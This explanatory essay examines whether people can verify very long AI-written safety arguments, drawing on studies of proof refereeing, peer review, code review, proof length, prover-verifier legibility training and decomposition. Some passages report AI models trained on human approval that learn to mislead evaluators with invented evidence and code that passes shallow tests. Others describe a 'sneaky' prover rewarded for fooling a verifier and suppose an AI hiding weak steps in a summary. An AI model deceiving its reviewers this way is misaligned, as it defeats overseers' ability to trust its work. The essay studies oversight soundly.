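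### When experts disagree about what counts as a flaw

On the other three proofs in Inglis and Alcock's study, the mathematicians split 7–5, 5–7 and 6–6. To test whether such splits occur because some readers miss errors, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument in undergraduate calculus (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, 2013). The mathematicians disagreed substantially. The researchers then showed those who had accepted the argument a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most did not change their minds, so they probably had not simply overlooked a mistake. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument.

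Mathematicians can agree on what a proof leaves out and still disagree about whether to accept it. One of the disputed arguments in Weber's study was a five-line proof that if 3 divides *n*², then 3 divides *n*. It relies on the unstated theorem that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors. All eight mathematicians in the study noticed the gap and knew how to fill it. Five rejected the proof, two accepted it, and one said it depended on whether the student who wrote it had already learnt the theorem.

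Disagreement of this kind is less common when a proof uses familiar methods. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report in their summary of the results that 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted a purely visual one, while agreement on the other three arguments exceeded 98%. Large AI-written justifications may resemble the disputed arguments more often than the typical ones. The bank would benefit from deciding in advance how much an argument may leave unstated. Otherwise, two competent engineers could disagree about the same file without either being mistaken.

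People's judgements of an argument also depend on who they think wrote it. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) told nine mathematicians that certain arguments came from colleagues or from students, and found that the mathematicians' judgements of identical arguments changed with the label. Some of Weber's participants said they deliberately took the author into account. They would work hard to make sense of an odd-looking step by a colleague, but would usually assume that a student had made a mistake.

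This habit saves time when the author's reputation is a good guide. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos argue in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* that some mathematicians gain high levels of conviction from authority, and that this can be appropriate. The engineer would have to decide whether to read an odd step from the AI as she would a colleague's or a student's. If the AI has usually been right, she may treat it as a colleague and explain away the one step that is wrong.

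### Planted errors in journal articles

Refereeing a research paper is closer to the engineer's task than judging a ten-line proof. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 87 editors of mathematics journals and 8 employees of the journals' publishers. They told him referees do not usually check a paper line by line. Referees tend to know where the key places are, check those in detail, and look more closely at anything suspicious. They rarely find a straightforward mistake. More often they reach a passage they cannot follow and ask the author to fill the gap.

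Choosing which places to check is different from skimming. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* reports an eye-tracking study of experts reading entire research papers. The study found no evidence that they skimmed a proof before reading it closely. Neither interviews nor eye movements can show how many errors a referee misses.

Medical journals have tested how well reviewers find errors by planting some in papers. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report mentioned about two of the weaknesses on average; 10% mentioned four or more, and 16% mentioned none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports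 helped reviewers find more.

In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors. Some reviewers attended a workshop after the first paper, some received a self-teaching package, and a control group had no training. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Training had only a small effect.

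Such articles usually run to a few thousand words, so one person can easily read a whole article. The reviewers still reported fewer than a third of the major errors. They may have noticed more than they reported, because a reviewer who has found a fatal problem has little reason to list eight others. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40% of them noticed that patients were assigned to treatments in a biased way, a flaw that can invalidate a trial.

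Several reviewers together would find more errors than one would. If each found 29% of the errors independently, two would find about half and five would find 82%. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because they tend to miss the same errors.

### Reading speed and defects in code

The best direct evidence on review speed comes from Kemerer and Paulk. They studied developers following the Personal Software Process, a training method in which people write short programs and record their time and every defect. Developers who reviewed more slowly removed a larger share of the defects, even after the analysis adjusted for ability. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs.

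Stopping to record each defect slows a reviewer down, which may explain part of this association. The developers were also reading their own short programs, so they knew what the code was meant to do, though they may not have noticed their own misunderstandings. The bank's engineer has to work out the purpose of code she did not write, so a rate that suited these developers may be too fast for her.

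If the bank gave her only 20 of the 200 hours she needs for the whole change, she would have to read 2,000 lines an hour, ten times the recommended rate.

### Length as a reason to believe

A long argument can also persuade people who have not examined it. Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, gave undergraduates either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for a compulsory final-year examination. Some students believed their own university might introduce the examination soon enough to affect them, and others believed it would not arrive for ten years.

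Students with nothing at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when all nine were weak. Students who expected to take the exam also found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three strong ones, but they found nine weak arguments less persuasive than three weak ones. They read more attentively than the other students, so they noticed more bad reasoning when there were more weak arguments.

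This is encouraging for a reviewer who cares about the outcome, but these students could understand every argument they read. Petty and Cacioppo's wider theory holds that people examine an argument closely only if they are both motivated and able to. The engineer may be highly motivated and still lack the knowledge or time to assess what she reads. She might then treat 300 numbered steps as a sign of thoroughness, as the students with nothing at stake did with nine weak arguments.

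People are fairly good at recognising bad arguments that are short and familiar. Psychologists in Finland asked 58 volunteers to label everyday arguments of a sentence or two as strong or weak. A typical weak argument was that cat owners must be more easygoing than other people because stroking a cat relieves stress. The volunteers made few errors. Partway through, the psychologists told some of them to follow their first impressions and others to think as carefully as they could. The careful group took longer, but the instructions had no significant effect on errors, though there was little room for improvement.

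Other experiments have found that people readily check whether a stated reason is true but often fail to check whether it supports the conclusion. They do better when researchers ask them to rate the two separately. This weakness matters more in long arguments. In a safety argument with hundreds of steps, every statement about the software could be true, yet together they could fail to show that payments go out only once. The bank could ask its reviewers to judge both truth and support for each part of the argument.

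### The Kepler conjecture

The most thorough attempt to referee a very long proof concerned the Kepler conjecture, which Johannes Kepler stated in 1611. It holds that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof with about 300 pages of mathematics and a large body of computer code and data.

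The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, appointed twelve referees under Gábor Fejes Tóth to check Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. They worked for several years and ran a seminar on the proof, then reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would not be able to certify the proof in future either. The journal published the mathematical part in 2005.

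These referees were experts checking an important theorem, and they had far more time than a bank would allow. There was still too much to check, although they had found no fatal flaw and no single step is known to have been too hard for them. Their 99% was a considered judgement rather than a measured success rate, since nobody has a collection of similar proofs from which to calculate one.

Hales responded by starting a project to check the whole proof with a proof assistant. The project finished in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), he says it took about 20 person-years and produced about 500,000 lines. The referees had been right about the theorem, but removing the remaining doubt required a proof even less readable than the one they had struggled with.

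AI has since made such projects much faster. Hales reports that an AI system took 11 days in 2026 to produce a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He also describes an AI-written formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, which its makers pruned from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. Line count is therefore an imperfect measure of how much reasoning a proof contains, because it also depends on how concisely the proof is written.

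### Answers trained to win approval

People who write proofs or medical papers usually want to be right, whereas an AI system trained on human approval may learn only to look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training on human approval. The researchers gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge each of a model's answers, from before and after this training. The model had to answer questions about long passages in one task and write programs in the other.

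The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The trained models had learnt to invent or select supporting evidence and to defend wrong answers with consistent arguments. Some of their programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests evaluators were likely to try, but failed on other inputs.

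Nobody had set out to train the models to deceive. The evaluators also had a time limit, and people with an hour might have caught many of the errors. But reviewers at work have time limits too, and the result shows how a justification can come to fit whatever checks they have time to make. The models of 2024 were much weaker than current ones. Stronger models may give fewer wrong answers, but people may also find the remaining ones harder to recognise.

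The more recent *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) compares human judgements with those of an AI checker that voted eight times on each of 600 mathematical proofs. People accepted 91.3% of the proofs that passed all eight votes and reported a substantive error in 7.5%. They accepted 68.4% of the proofs with even one vote against them and reported a substantive error in 30.2%. They accepted 2.8% of the proofs that failed all eight votes.

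People and the checker usually agreed, but these figures don't measure how many errors the people missed, because the comparison uses the human verdict as the correct answer. If the people and the checker both overlooked the same flaw, the proof would count as a success. Planted errors avoid this problem, but only if whoever plants them understands the argument well enough to know that each one is an error.

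### What length itself does

The mathematicians' perfect score on flawed proofs is not directly comparable to the medical reviewers' 29%, because the two tasks were scored differently. A mathematician succeeded by finding one fatal flaw, whereas a reviewer's score depended on how many of the errors they listed. In the study by Godlee and colleagues, 84% of reviewers mentioned at least one of the eight weaknesses. That is much closer to the mathematicians' result, although noticing one weakness does not always lead a reviewer to reject a paper. The texts also differed in subject, and the readers in how much they had at stake, so the gap cannot be attributed to length alone.

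A flaw is not necessarily harder to find in a longer argument. Suppose a reader has a 90% chance of catching each flaw, whether the argument has ten pages or a thousand. If the longer argument contains ten flaws, she is almost certain to catch at least one, which is enough to reject it. But her chance of catching all ten, which she would need to do to repair the argument, is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

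This assumes that each flaw is visible on its own page. Some flaws are conflicts between two distant passages, and the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the text. Ten pages make 45 pairs of pages, while a thousand make 499,500. An index or a good structure can rule out most of these pairs, so a well-organised long argument may be easier to check than a badly organised short one.

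The assumption that reviewers apply a steady standard is also doubtful. The Kepler referees ran out of energy, and the developers who reviewed code faster found a smaller share of its defects. In both cases, length made the review worse by using up time or stamina. A reader with little at stake may not try to examine a long argument, and may take its length as a point in its favour. None of these experiments tested the same flaw in a short and a long version of one argument while keeping the difficulty, the time per page and the reward for finding the flaw the same. The effect of length alone on error detection is therefore unknown.

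In her 20 hours, the engineer could read all 40,000 lines at ten times the recommended rate, or read 4,000 lines at the recommended 200 an hour and leave the rest. If she read the 4,000 lines and caught half of the defects in them, and defects were spread evenly, she would find about 5% of the total. Reading everything would find more only if she still caught more than 5% of the defects at the faster speed. Kemerer and Paulk's figures are for careful reviews, so she can't use them to determine whether she would.

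## Why not ask the AI for a shorter justification?

The bank's engineer could send the safety argument back and ask for something she can read in an afternoon. She might mean any of three things. A shorter complete argument still contains every step needed to reach the conclusion from facts she already accepts. A summary keeps only the main steps. An explanation is meant to help her understand why the code is safe, perhaps through a diagram or a worked example, and need not contain the argument.

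The reviewer can check a shorter complete argument in place of the original. If it holds, the change is safe, even if the original contained a mistake. A summary can't replace the original in this way because it may omit the mistake. If one of the original's 300 steps is false and the AI picks 20 at random for the summary, the false step has only a one in 15 chance of being included. An AI that had learned to please reviewers might leave out exactly the steps that look weak. An explanation of why this kind of code is usually safe can also be correct even when this particular code is unsafe.

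Even a careful summary leaves the reader dependent on the original proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof, written with the help of several AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright. A mathematician who checked every page would know that the hypothesis is true if the thirteen statements are, but would still have to rely on the machine-checked proof for the statements themselves.

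### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The original Riemann proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*. Volunteers first tried to shrink it by deleting code that the final theorem never used. This could remove at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled, according to Jay's (2026) report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

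Rewriting worked far better. Five days after the original appeared, Luke Sernau and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, working with its AI system Claude, posted a new version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein reports that it proves exactly the same theorems and passed every check he ran, as the original had. A computer can build it in one or two hours, compared with 21 for the original.

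The deletions had achieved little because nearly all of the original code was in use. The final argument took up about 1.1 million lines, or 6.6% of the code, and the rest built mathematical tools that the argument needed. The 76,000 lines contain both the argument and the tools, so almost every part of the original must have been much longer than necessary.

Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions of the original ran to more than 250,000 pages, about four times Landymore's figure. Jay scales this down in proportion to the length of the code and estimates that the short version would fill fewer than 1,300 pages. The estimate is rough because a line of the short version may contain more reasoning than a line of the original. If it is about right, a mathematician reading ten pages a day could finish in a little over four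 months.

Sernau and his colleagues also posted an edition meant for human readers, with documentation and a guide to its structure. It has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact edition. A surveyable argument has to be clear as well as short, and past a certain point, cutting lines makes it harder to follow.

Other recent proofs also became shorter soon after they appeared. The 24-dimensional sphere-packing proof that Hales describes, for example, lost more than half of its lines. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler refutations within days.

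Shortening is not always worth the trouble, though. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company used AI to complete a formal proof about sphere packing in eight dimensions that a team of mathematicians was already working on. The team tried to clean up the AI's code, then decided to throw it away and write the proof properly, still with plenty of help from AI. Famous theorems also attract people willing to do this kind of rewriting. The engineer's safety argument may interest nobody outside the bank, so she would probably depend on the same AI to shorten it.

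Avigad and colleagues also give a reason to check any short version separately. They say that many of the informal write-ups in a large release of mathematics by OpenAI differ from the corresponding formal proofs in subtle or significant ways. A reader who has checked a write-up therefore can't assume that she has also checked the formal proof, or vice versa.

Unlike a mathematician, the engineer can ask the AI to change the code as well as the argument. Suppose every payment had to pass through one small program that rejects any payment whose number it has already recorded. To rule out double payment, the AI would then need to show only that no payment can bypass this program, that a retried payment keeps its number, and that the program never loses a recorded number. The new design might run more slowly, but the bank may accept that in exchange for an argument its engineer can read.

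### How short can a proof get?

Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that some theorems have no short proof without additional assumptions. In 1936 the logician Kurt Gödel announced what is now called his speed-up theorem, which concerns how much shorter proofs can be in a stronger system of axioms. For example, let S be a consistent system of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let G be the sentence "G has no proof in S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols".

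1. Suppose G did have such a short proof in S. Then S could also prove that G is false, simply by writing out the short proof and checking it. S would contradict itself.
2. S is consistent, so G has no such short proof. This is exactly what G states, so G is true.
3. S can prove G by going through every text with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirming that none of them is a proof of G. But by step 2, every proof of G in S has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.
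4. Now add to S the axiom that S is consistent. The reasoning in steps 1 and 2 becomes a proof of G, and it is short enough to write down.

Replacing 10¹⁰⁰ with a larger number widens the gap. Gödel's theorem is that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorems have a shortest proof in the weaker system that is longer than f(n), where n is the length of their shortest proof in the stronger system.

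The short proof of G needs an extra assumption, which S cannot prove if S is consistent. An AI could shorten the safety argument in the same way. It might replace 200 steps about database failures with the assumption that the database never loses a record. This is reasonable if the engineer has separate grounds for the assumption, perhaps from years of running that database. Otherwise, she has less to read only because the AI has left out the argument for something she needs to know. Before she accepts a shorter version, she should ask the AI to list any assumptions that the longer one did not make.

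Keeping the assumptions fixed doesn't guarantee a short proof either. Suppose a computable formula could use the length of any provable statement to set a limit on the length of its shortest proof. A computer could then check whether any statement has a proof by trying every text up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can settle such questions in general, so no such formula exists, and some short statements must have only enormous proofs.

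None of this shows whether a particular long proof could be shorter. A computer could in principle check every shorter text to see whether it is a proof, but there are far too many texts of even a few hundred symbols to try them all. The 76,000-line Riemann proof may be close to the shortest possible or much longer than necessary.

One of the longest known proofs concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The whole numbers up to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple, and a list showing each number's group is enough to prove it. Once 7,825 is included, no such division exists. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved this in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, using a computer search that took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a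 proof of almost 200 terabytes.

They also published a compressed file of 68 gigabytes, roughly 3,000 times smaller than the full proof. Anyone can use it to reconstruct the proof, but a computer has to do the reconstruction and check the result. The compression saves storage but doesn't produce an argument that a person could check. Even 68 gigabytes would fill more than 20 million pages if printed as text.

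*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of the theorem, which made the proof longer to make it easier to verify. The rebuilt proof took up 175 terabytes, and converting it to a more detailed format brought it to 389. The extra detail spared the checking program much of the work of finding why each step followed, and the program never needed more than 67 megabytes of memory. It still took about 2,600 days of processor time. The theorem may have a short proof that nobody has found, but for now anyone who wants to be sure of it has to rely on computers.

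### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Even if a shorter argument exists, the AI has to be able to write it in a form that people can check. Training an AI only to get correct answers can make its arguments harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school arithmetic problems and rewarded it only for reaching the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people who had 45 seconds to judge a solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on the model's earlier ones.

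Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train the model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check. This prover-verifier training, which they adapted from earlier work, has four steps:

1. The large model, acting as prover, writes many solutions to each problem, some of them wrong.
2. The researchers use the known answers to train a small model, the verifier, to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. In the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute.
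3. They train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the deceptive role, which the paper calls "sneaky", it earns rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training material, train a fresh verifier and begin another round.

The deceptive prover forces the verifier to improve. If a confident tone or a neat layout earns a high score, the deceptive prover will learn to use it. The next verifier is trained on many wrong solutions with that tone or layout and learns to ignore it. Over several rounds, the verifier has to rely more on whether the steps are right, and the helpful prover gains more by making correct steps easy to recognize.

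The deceptive prover's mistakes became harder to spot as training went on. In one late example, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a 50-dollar gallon of paint covers 400. The solution is set out clearly, but it gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raises the number of gallons needed from three to four, and each flatmate's share from 75 dollars to 100.

To test whether the training helped people, the researchers asked 75 raters to judge solutions, again with 45 seconds for each. They excluded four raters who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgements. The raters became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from one round to the next. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they had judged the untrained model's, although the trained model solved many more problems. An earlier test suggested that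 the deceptive prover's solutions became harder for people to judge. But that test had only ten raters, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

OpenAI reports that training for legibility in this way improved accuracy only half as much as training for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the final scores at 60% for the legible model and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. A bank might well prefer the less accurate model, since an error that its engineer catches does less harm than one she approves.

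To avoid losing accuracy, Kim and Lee trained one model to solve the problems and another to translate its solutions into a form that a small verifier could check. On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%. A single model that had to solve and explain at once scored 22.3%, though Kim and Lee note that it may have done badly partly because it had no space to reason before writing its solution.

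The translator preserved accuracy because its training rewarded it for keeping the solver's answer. The same reward led it to keep wrong answers, and the solver was wrong on 43% of the problems. In those cases, the reader has to find the error in a tidied-up argument for a false conclusion. Kim and Lee saw that the translations became shorter and better organised, but did not test whether people could judge them more accurately. Their models were also small and several years old, so the experiment is weak evidence about what the best systems of 2026 could do.

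Both experiments used school arithmetic, which the raters could have worked out themselves with a little more time. The experiments also relied on answer keys, without which nobody can tell which solutions should count as deceptive. The bank could build a rough answer key from old software changes whose failures came to light later, but it would omit failures nobody noticed.

The gap between prover and verifier matters too. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier with only a ten-thousandth of the prover's training compute, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round. The researchers could not rule out poor training settings as the cause. But if very weak verifiers are unsuitable, training may be unable to make an argument legible to a reviewer who is far less capable than the system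 that wrote it.

### When an explanation helps

An explanation is easier to get than a complete argument and may be more pleasant to read, but it can mislead. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 80 people recruited online judged factual claims using either a search engine or a language model's explanations. Zhang and colleagues note that the explanations saved time, but people relied on them too much when they were wrong. Si and colleagues concluded that such explanations may not reliably replace reading the passages a search finds, especially when mistakes have serious consequences.

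Later models can argue persuasively for false claims when someone tells them to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. The models changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy found the model more informative and reported more trust in AI than people who heard the case against it. A later correction reversed the effect on the beliefs of those who heard the case for the conspiracy.

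Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation. Their example is a maze where a person must decide whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. If the AI just answers yes, she must trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also highlights a path, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. This check works even if the AI guessed the answer first and found the path afterwards. She can even benefit from an AI that is worse at mazes than she is, because she will notice when its path fails.

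Fok and Weld applied this test to 29 results from earlier studies. In all five cases where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such benefit. The remaining three were unclear because people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Many of the unhelpful explanations listed the features that had most influenced the AI. For example, a judge might learn that a defendant's age influenced a prediction of reoffending, but this doesn't tell the judge whether the prediction is correct.

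The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were published. The tasks also differed in other ways. For example, a person can look up the answer to a trivia question, but not whether a defendant will commit another crime. The task may therefore explain much of the difference, and Fok and Weld themselves argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification with any kind of explanation.

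Whether a short check is possible can also depend on the AI's answer. A highlighted path proves that a maze has a way out, but a dead end does not prove that there is none. Similarly, in the Pythagorean problem, a list of 7,824 numbers settled one case, while the next took a 200-terabyte proof. The AI tells the engineer that no sequence of events makes its new code pay a customer twice, and no single example can establish that. If it instead said that a double payment was possible, it could show her one sequence of events that causes it, and she could replay it in a few minutes.

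## Does it help to give each reviewer one small step?

If the bank can't get a short safety argument, it could divide the long one among reviewers. In this approach, called decomposition, each reviewer sees only one small step. Nobody has to read all 40,000 lines, but each reviewer has to be able to tell whether a step holds without seeing the rest.

The usual layout is a tree. The root claim is that every payment goes out exactly once, for the right amount, to the right account. The subclaims supporting it are that no payment goes out twice, none gets lost, and nothing changes the amount or the account number. Each subclaim has its own support underneath, and every branch ends in something a person can examine directly, such as ten lines of code. One judge sees the root claim and its subclaims, and says whether the root claim would be true if all the subclaims were. Another sees one subclaim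 and the ten lines of code beneath it.

The bank then applies the weakest-step rule, under which the argument fails if the judges reject any one step. If the evidence at the bottom is right and every step holds, the claims one level up are true, then the claims above those, and so on to the root, but one bad step leaves the root claim without support.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed an AI training method called iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI model answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. The improved model helps the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The person always has help with the parts of an answer they must judge. But the 2018 experiments used algorithmic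 problems, which people already know how to split up.

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied whether and when a group can do complex thinking if each member sees very little of the problem. It called this subject factored cognition.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought reported an experiment with reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it. They had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. In either case, the expert then built a tree of subclaims and short quotations to support the claim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Judges who had not read the review saw one step at a time and estimated how likely its claim was to be true.

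The experts made 51 trees. Of the 49 that had at least four judgments on every step, 24 supported true claims and 25 supported false ones. The judges made 2,722 judgments on three versions of the arguments: the bare claim, the claim with quotations, and a two-level tree with about four steps. They did no better than chance on the bare claims. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to guess, they got 20 of the 51 right.

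Ought needed two settings to turn these estimates into verdicts. One determined whose estimate counted when several judges had seen the same step, from the most doubtful judge to the most trusting. The other was the lowest estimate that let a step pass. These are some results for the two-level trees, where precision is the share of accepted claims that were true and recall is the share of true claims that passed:

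| Whose estimate counts | Lowest passing estimate | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the most doubtful judge (1st percentile) | 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| A fairly doubtful judge (25th percentile) | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| The middle judge (50th percentile) | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The 91% comes from only 11 accepted claims, 10 of them true, and accepting one more false claim would have lowered it to 83%. The procedure accepted 4% of the false claims and rejected 58% of the true ones. Those error rates add up to 62%, well below the 100% expected from a reviewer who can't tell good arguments from bad. With the settings in the last row, the error rates add up to 91%.

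Ought chose the settings in the first row after seeing the data, to get the best recall with precision above 80%. The results would probably be worse on new arguments. The second level of the tree may not have helped. Claims with quotations alone reached 82% precision and 65% accuracy at their own best settings, and the experiment could not show whether the difference from two-level trees was real. Ought's staff wrote the claims and had instructions to choose ones that suited two-level trees.

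Judges often disagreed about the same step. On average they leaned towards believing a claim even when it was false, which helps explain why the most doubtful judge was the most useful.

### What a single step leaves out

Ought's staff examined nine false claims that had passed. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a film reviewer was glad the film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were about the film's politics, its political reception, and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading despite the ban. Together they seemed to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. None of the subclaims connected the excitement to the politics. The second expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and the review had no line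 about the missing connection.

The bank could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the AI lists four ways in which a payment might go out twice and shows that the code prevents each one. Four judges check the four subclaims and correctly find them true. If there is a fifth way, only the judge of the step above has a chance of noticing it. She would need to know the whole payment system to do that, and decomposition was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

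Other failures came from context spread across the review. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, supported by quotations describing them as kids and brats. The review made clear that they were older, but through scattered remarks that were hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal. A few short quotations can also be weak support for a true claim, because a critic can spend two paragraphs conveying that a film is inventive without saying so in any one sentence.

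Many steps also remained complex, requiring judges to weigh fine points of wording or decide how much a rebuttal weakened the evidence. Ought suggested larger trees with simpler steps. But with smaller steps, judges may see less of the surrounding text and may find it harder to notice what is missing.

### Giving a step its context back

AI judges have the same difficulty. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested whether four of them could tell right values from wrong ones in the instructions that an AI agent sends to a software tool. They scored the right value above a wrong one at least 92% of the time when they could see the earlier step containing its source. Without that step, they did so only 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

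Even with the evidence in view, a judge may not know which of it bears on the step. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 complex claims from social media into 1,169 parts. An AI fact-checker scored 0.56 out of 1 on the undivided claims. It scored 0.63 when each part came with a correct verdict and its own matching evidence, and 0.59 when each part came with a correct verdict but the same undivided evidence. When an AI's own verdicts replaced the correct ones, with the evidence still undivided, the score fell to 0.43, which was worse than not splitting the claims at all.

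In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to give each step the context it needs. An AI model rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks, each stating its assumptions, its conclusion and the reasoning between them. The model then checks each block separately, taking as given the earlier results that the block uses. One competition proof established early on that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later step wrongly took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The mistake is easy to miss in a long proof, but it is easy to see when the earlier result appears next to the step that misuses it.

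Expert referees found 24 errors in 16 research-level proofs written by AI. The method found 66% of these errors in a single run, while the same model found 54% when it read the whole proof. The share of objections that were false alarms was similar for both. Both methods did worse on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected mistakes. Even after eight runs, each missed about 40% of the known errors.

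Splitting solutions into steps did not produce the gain on its own. When Barkallah and colleagues gave a judge only one step of an original competition solution, it missed more errors and raised more false alarms than a judge that saw the whole solution. The rewriting therefore seems to matter. It can also change the proof's meaning, so the researchers added a check against the original.

People can benefit from a well-divided text as well. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), a model split up AI-written programs for people who had to repair them. With this help, experts repaired 90% of the programs instead of 56.7%, and non-experts repaired 63.3% instead of 30%. But these people were working on whole programs, so the result supports dividing a text for one reader more than giving each reader a single piece. Zhang and colleagues have proposed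 a human study comparing three conditions: reviewing everything at once, reviewing small parts with fixed evidence, and reviewing small parts with more evidence on request. The study would separate the benefit of small steps from the benefit of being able to request missing evidence.

### The cost of false alarms

A judge who has all the context she needs will still sometimes reject a good step. Suppose this happens with 2% of good steps, independently of one another. The errors accumulate as they do along any chain, and a valid argument of 100 steps passes only if it triggers no false alarm:

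P(valid argument passes) = 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

Passing is still good evidence that a change is safe. If an unsafe change has exactly one bad step, which its judge catches 90% of the time, the argument for that change passes about 1.4% of the time, roughly a tenth as often as a valid one. But if 95 of 100 changes are safe, the bank will approve only about 13 of those 95 and send back the other 82. For 90% of valid 100-step arguments to pass, judges could wrongly reject only about one good step in 1,000. For the same share of valid 300,000-step arguments to pass, the limit is about one in 2.8 million.

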